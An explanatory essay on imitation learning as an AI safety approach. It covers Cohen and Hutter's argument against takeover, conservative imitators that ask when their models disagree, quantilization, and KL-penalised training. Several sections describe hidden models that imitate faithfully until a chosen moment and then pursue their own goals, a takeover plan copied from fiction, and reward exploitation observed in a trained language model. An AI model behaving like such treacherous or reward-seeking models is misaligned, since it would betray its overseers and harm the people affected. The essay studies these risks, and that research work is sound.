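Cohen and Hutter reconstruct Krueger's reasoning as a claim that "do this as well as possible" is often a simpler description than "do this as a human would", because the second has to include human limits. They reply that the simpler description doesn't fit the data. Even very thorough human work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of the result. People's actions might happen to be the best possible ones in some situations, but a predictor has to account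 for all its data, and a model in which people plan perfectly in a few situations and like humans in the rest would be needlessly complicated.

Data that contradict a simpler description soon outweigh a preference for simplicity. Suppose the description with human limits is 20 bits longer than that of a perfect planner, which makes the perfect planner about a million times as probable before any data are seen. If the human description makes each recorded decision four times as probable as the other does, the two descriptions are about equally probable after ten decisions. After twenty, the human description is about a million times as probable.

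This works only for limits that affect the recorded decisions. The worker's mistakes show that she isn't a perfect planner, but a planner could make all her mistakes and still plan a hundred years ahead. If every recording lasts an hour and offers no opportunity to take over the warehouse, a planner with a limited horizon and one without may pack the same way, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish them.

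In a 2019 online discussion, *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen gave Krueger a version of the reply. He argued that if people planned in the dangerous way, their recorded behaviour would include dangerous acts. It doesn't, so a Bayesian learner would immediately discard the hypothesis that people plan that way. Krueger called this a very good argument, but he was thinking of neural networks. A network might suddenly learn that people plan, and only later learn which shortcuts and restrictions they plan with. Until then, it would plan without human limits. This version of the worry is less serious if the network can't act until its training has finished, because it concerns a stage of training.

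Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters. He wrote that small errors in imitation may be harmless, and that developers could restrict the learner to models that don't plan.

### When a lack of skill makes the copy safer

Another objection comes from a story by Gwern Branwen about an AI that comes to believe it is the superintelligence in a story and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator continuing such a story predicts what a human author would write. The author doesn't know how to take over the world, so they would describe the takeover only in outline. Carrying out that description in the real world wouldn't achieve a takeover, even if the author's keyboard were connected to the internet.

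Here the imitator is safe because the person it imitates lacks a skill. Some chess networks outplayed the people they copied by cancelling out their errors, but this can't produce a workable plan to take over the world if none of the people copied has one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2023 that a system able to simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must itself contain that ability. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but argue that predicting people requires only human planning, which is fairly good and a bit lazy, and not planning that uses every available resource. They also point out that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. Part of the imitator might calculate which emails a person would send to get computers manufactured, but no computers will be made unless something sends the emails.

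The remaining three objections concern a hidden part of the imitator that pursues its own goals. In Paul Christiano's version, the predictor gives some weight to a model that predicts people correctly until a chosen moment, when a "mistake" would serve someone else's interests. Cohen and Hutter consider such models too complicated to receive much weight. They are more cautious about a similar objection by Hubinger and colleagues, because part of their answer depends on how future networks will be built.

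### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

An imitator can protect itself against a model that betrays it by acting only when its other plausible models agree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does this. Earlier guarantees for imitation assumed a world that restarts, like that of a driver who gets a new car after every crash. Theirs applies to a world that never restarts, in which the imitator learns while it acts:

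1. Start with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Update the weights whenever she chooses an action herself.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator and do what she chooses.

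Suppose the packing robot has two models of the worker, both equally plausible, and three possible actions:

| Action | First model | Second model | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the container out | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Put it back on the shelf | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Throw it off the bench | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ask the worker | – | – | 0.20 |

The robot leaves the container out 50% of the time, puts it back 30% of the time and asks the other 20%. It never throws the container on its own initiative. If the first model is true, the worker doesn't throw containers either, so none get thrown. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two models and throw the container 5% of the time, even if the worker never would.

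If the second model is true, the worker throws the container one time in ten. The robot asks her 20% of the time, so the container goes off the bench only 2% of the time. Whichever model is true, the robot's own choices and her answers together never make an action more than 1.2 times as likely as if she worked alone. For example, if the first model is true, the probability of putting the container back is 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.36, compared with her 0.30.

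Her answers also help the robot decide between the models. If the first model is true, the second model's weight falls below 5% after about 20 answers on average. With α = 0.05, the robot then drops the second model and stops asking.

### How strong the bounds are

Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks less and less often. Let θ be its probability of asking at a given decision, A the number of actions, and w the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator. Then

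expected sum of θ³ over all decisions ≤ s, where s = (A / α³) × (24/w + 12)

probability that the true model is always among those kept ≥ 1 − α/w

Because the sum of θ³ is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking. A smaller α makes the imitator safer but increases the number of questions it may ask. In the example with two models, w is ½. With α = 0.05, there is at least a 90% chance that the true model is always among those kept, and s is 1.44 million. With α = 0.005, the chance is at least 99% and s is 1.44 billion.

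The bound on asking is very loose. If the first model is true, the robot gets its 20 answers in about 100 decisions, and the sum of θ³ is only about 0.8.

A further theorem covers events that the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause. If such an event has probability P over t decisions when she acts alone, then

probability with the imitator ≤ t²s / (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³, where x = t²s / (27P)

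This bound applies while the true model is among those kept, and only if an action has the same effects whoever chose it. The bound approaches zero as P does, but extremely slowly. For the robot with α = 0.05, over 1,000 decisions, it falls below 1 only when P is less than about 1 in 10^4,900. The protection is much stronger for something she would never do. The imitator can't choose it while the true model is among those kept, because that model gives it a probability of zero.

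Cohen and colleagues also tested the imitator on an invented travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if they see strong evidence that the recommendations no longer match their tastes. The imitator started with 531,441 models of the employee. For one possible recommendation, the models it kept gave probabilities from 11% to 44%, so it used the lowest, 11%. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

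The theorem doesn't explain this success. With the test's settings, s is about 2 × 10^50, while the sum of θ³ can't exceed the number of time steps, which was 32,768. The authors think much tighter bounds are possible.

The theorems also require the true model of the demonstrator to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic for a real person. The developer has to guess w to set α. If α is a fixed fraction of w, halving w makes s about 16 times as large. A long initial period in which the demonstrator makes every decision can help, because it usually rules out most of the wrong models.

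In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that introduced the method, one reader described a case in which this wouldn't help. If each wrong model differs from the true one at a single decision, and that decision is different for each model, the imitator has to ask at every one of those decisions, so a million models could require nearly a million questions. Cohen replied that any ordinary observation would probably rule out at least half of the models, so about 40 answers would reduce a trillion models to one. Such observations wouldn't rule out models that imitate the person perfectly until a chosen moment. The reader thought these might be 100 bits simpler than the true model, in which case there would be too many of them for the method to work. Cohen expected them to be more complicated, because they have to predict the person correctly and also decide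 when to stop.

Other readers worried about using the method with neural networks. Running many models takes a lot of compute, and networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. If all the kept models share an error, they don't disagree, so the imitator doesn't query the person it is imitating. Dawid and Skene's method fails for the same reason when annotators share their errors. Cohen claimed only a theoretical solution, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

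### The person's mistakes remain

All these bounds compare the imitator with the demonstrator. If the worker knocks over a shelf in one shift out of 100, none of them implies that the robot will do so less often. If the demonstrator means harm, the guarantee gives no protection, because the robot can satisfy it by reproducing everything she does.

Asking for help doesn't correct her mistakes either, because the imitator asks only when it is unsure what she would do. The worker with the false belief about the bench always puts the container back, so every plausible model predicts this and the robot copies her without asking. If it did ask, she would tell it to put the container back.

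An imitator of a novice will ask more often than an imitator of an expert only if the novice is harder to predict, and it may not ask more often even then. If every kept model predicts that she chooses at random, their probabilities add up to 1, so the imitator copies her random choices and never asks. The developer has to judge her skill beforehand, by one of the methods in the earlier cases, and the theorems take that judgement as given.

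A person who is reliable in ordinary circumstances may be unreliable in strange ones. In the 2019 discussion, Cohen proposed running many fast imitations of people, some managing others, to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. One reader asked what would happen when the imitations realised that they were imitations, or when some of the managers became ambitious. No person has been in that position, so there is no record of how people behave in it. Cohen answered that the imitations should be trained on well-adjusted people, and that the real people should decide whenever an imitation is unsure. He doubted that strange circumstances would lead such people to kill everyone.

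The argument about extinction faces the same difficulty. No human has ever controlled everyone else, but no human has had thousands of fast copies of themselves either. Even a faithful copy of someone who has never had much power doesn't give us strong evidence about what she would do with it.

### What an accurate copy costs

The same reader thought that developers would build a dangerous AI before they could imitate people accurately enough to be safe. Imitating someone requires modelling her habits, biases and memories, most of which are irrelevant to the task. A system that only has to succeed at the task can ignore them, and it may not need to understand people's values in detail to harm people.

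Cohen replied that a system capable of taking over the world would have to predict how people would respond to its plans, so it would need a good model of them too. It would also have to predict their responses to plans it never carried out, while an imitator needs to predict only what people do in the situations it meets. He conceded that a system trained on rewards needs less data than an imitator for chess, where it doesn't have to model people, and somewhat less for driving.

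Chess engines surpassed every human long before Maia learned to predict human moves, which supports the reader's view. It is harder to say whether AI would also surpass humans before learning to predict them in tasks where success depends on outwitting people.

### Choosing the person's best actions

A perfect copy has no more skill than the person, so developers who want more skill have to depart from it. *Quantilization*, which Taylor described in 2016, limits how far they depart. The system uses a score to rank the actions the person might take, then draws at random from the best 1%, keeping the person's relative probabilities within that group. If the worker packs a tray in 20 moves once in 100 attempts, and the score favours fewer moves, the robot can pack it in 20 moves every time.

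The risk grows by a factor of 100 at most. Suppose she would do something disastrous once in a million attempts and the score wrongly ranks this highest. The whole of that one in a million falls within the best 1%, so its probability becomes

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

This holds however badly the developer chose the score, but the same factor limits the gain in skill. If the worker would find a brilliant way of packing once in a million attempts, the robot would find it at most once in 10,000.

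This bound holds only if the system selects whole courses of action. If it instead selects the best 1% separately at each of three decisions, the three factors of 100 multiply to a million. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, each of which the person would take with a probability of 1 in 100. The person would cause it one time in a million, but the system would be certain to cause it if each step scores highest.

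The bound also applies to the person's true probabilities, which a developer using an imitator doesn't have. If the person would never take a disastrous action but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, selection can raise that probability to 1 in 100.

### Training for reward while staying close to the copy

Developers who use RLHF usually limit how far the trained model may depart from the original predictor. They measure the departure by *KL divergence*:

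KL = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / b(a))

Here p(a) is the probability that the trained model takes action a, and b(a) is the probability that the original does. The KL divergence measures how much evidence an observer would gain per action, on average, that the trained model was acting. If b(a) is one in a million and the trained model always takes action a, the KL divergence is 13.8.

Limiting KL protects less against rare disasters than quantilization does. Quantilizing to the best 1% produces a KL of at most ln 100, or about 4.6, and can raise the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in 10,000. A system limited only to a KL below 4.6 could cause the same disaster 38% of the time, because KL is an average and the system can stay close to the original in everything else.

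In practice, developers often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL from the reward. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this amounts to treating the original model as a prior and the reward as evidence. The best policy is

p(a) ∝ b(a) × exp(r(a) / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ, multiplied by the original probabilities. If λ is 1 and the reward for an action is 10 units higher than for everything else, its odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and one in a million becomes about 2%.

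These examples assume that the original model has the right probabilities. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study the case where the original model is a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator hasn't seen enough to rule out many things that she would never do, so it has to give them some probability. If it assigns a 1% probability to her disabling an alarm, a trained system can disable the alarm 1% of the time with zero KL from the imitator, even though its KL from the person, who would never do it, is infinite.

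Their main theorem shows that this gap can allow almost any behaviour. Any model of the person can be altered by adding an instruction to do whatever earns nearly the highest reward once a certain new event happens. Until then, the altered model makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so no amount of data can count against it. If the instruction takes Δ bits to write, a preference for simplicity gives the altered model at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The trained system can then follow the instruction with a total KL divergence of at most about Δ bits.

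Suppose the goal, the event and the rest of the instruction take 60 bits to specify. A limit of 60 bits over the system's whole lifetime then doesn't exclude the behaviour, even though it averages only 0.006 bits per action over 10,000 actions, because the system can use all 60 bits when the event happens.

More recordings of the person barely help. As recordings accumulate, it becomes harder to find a simple event that has never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of such an event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They mention self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

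The theorem shows that a high-reward policy can satisfy the limit, but whether that policy is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect, so earning nearly the maximum is likely to be harmful. They also trained the language model Mixtral-8x7B for reward with a KL penalty, and found that the trained model exploited the original model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. The result was bad but not catastrophic, and they say that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

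They propose keeping the system close to the conservative imitator instead. In the earlier table, an average of the two models gives 5% to throwing the container, and a system seeking reward can raise that 5%. The conservative imitator uses the lowest probability, which is zero, and no reward can raise it. They describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The method requires too much computation to use, so they haven't been able to test it.

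It would also restrict the system's skill. One commenter on the paper argued that people can recognise a good result even when they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Someone might reward a cure for malaria that depended on experiments she would never have thought of. A system limited to what she might have done can't run those experiments unless a plausible model of her would run them.

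### Asking for work that no person could produce

A developer might also try to get more skill from a predictor by asking for better work. As with flawed code, the predictor continues a text according to who probably wrote it, so a prompt that introduces an excellent proof should lead it to write like an excellent mathematician.

This stops working if the request is for something that people almost never achieve. Suppose that, before taking a proof's difficulty into account, the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a machine being the author. If a human manages the proof once in 1,000 attempts and a machine once in ten, the odds are still about 10 to 1 that the author is human. If a human manages it once in 10 million attempts and a machine once in 100, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the author is a machine.

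The predictor would then be imitating a machine, and Cohen and Hutter's argument wouldn't apply, because it relies on the target being human. The machine might have its own goals and write a proof that serves them. Removing machine-written text from the training data makes the predictor less likely to infer a machine author. But if it has learned that machines can write, a machine may still be its best explanation for superhuman work.

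### When the copy is less skilled than the person

Imitation can also cause harm when the robot is less skilled than the person it copies. An experienced worker may carry four trays at once because she drops them only once in 100 trips. A robot that copies her decision but drops them 40 times in 100 would do better to make two trips. Cloning doesn't teach it that, because it rewards the robot for choosing as she would, whether or not it can carry out the choice. A robot that had inferred her goal could choose a plan that suits its own abilities.

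Christiano raised this problem in *Against mimicry*, with an example about building blocks. Cohen replied in *Just Imitate Humans?* that a good enough predictor with enough data will learn every skill of the person's that it is capable of learning. He added that asking for a system that simply solves the task amounts to wishing for the safe and capable AI that nobody yet knows how to build. His reply answers the problem for a predictor that lacks data, but not for a robot with clumsier hands than the person. The conservative imitator has the same weakness, since it may predict exactly what the worker would do and so never ask for help, even if it can't do the same thing itself.

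People also differ from most imitators in that they keep learning. In 2025, Cole Wyeth proposed a way to build safe AI in which a person takes advice from a slightly more intelligent system, and an imitator then learns to act like the two of them together. His case that the imitation would be safe relied on Cohen and Hutter's argument. Steven Byrnes objected that imitation may capture what someone can do at one moment, but not how they work out new things over weeks and months.

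Byrnes proposed a test using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Researchers would train it to a rating of 2500, recording every stage of its improvement. They would then train an ordinary network on that record and run it with its weights fixed. Byrnes was confident that the network wouldn't improve to 3500 as AlphaZero would. Wyeth agreed about present networks, but thought a future imitator could improve that much if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero. He argued that a good enough copy of a person would learn because people learn.

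A developer could instead add a separate method of learning to the imitator. Byrnes replied that the result would no longer be a pure imitator, so the argument for its safety wouldn't cover it. For example, if a program learns Pac-Man from people who are always kind to the ghosts, and then keeps improving by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind to them. Wyeth said he meant a system that learns only by imitation, but imitates people faithfully over longer periods.

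Byrnes and Wyeth didn't settle their disagreement. If Byrnes is right, a pure imitator stays near the skill its demonstrators had when they were recorded, and any method that lets it improve needs its own safety argument. If Wyeth is right, the imitator could gain skill the way a person does, but its developer would then have to trust the person a demonstrator would become after years of learning, which no recording of her shows.
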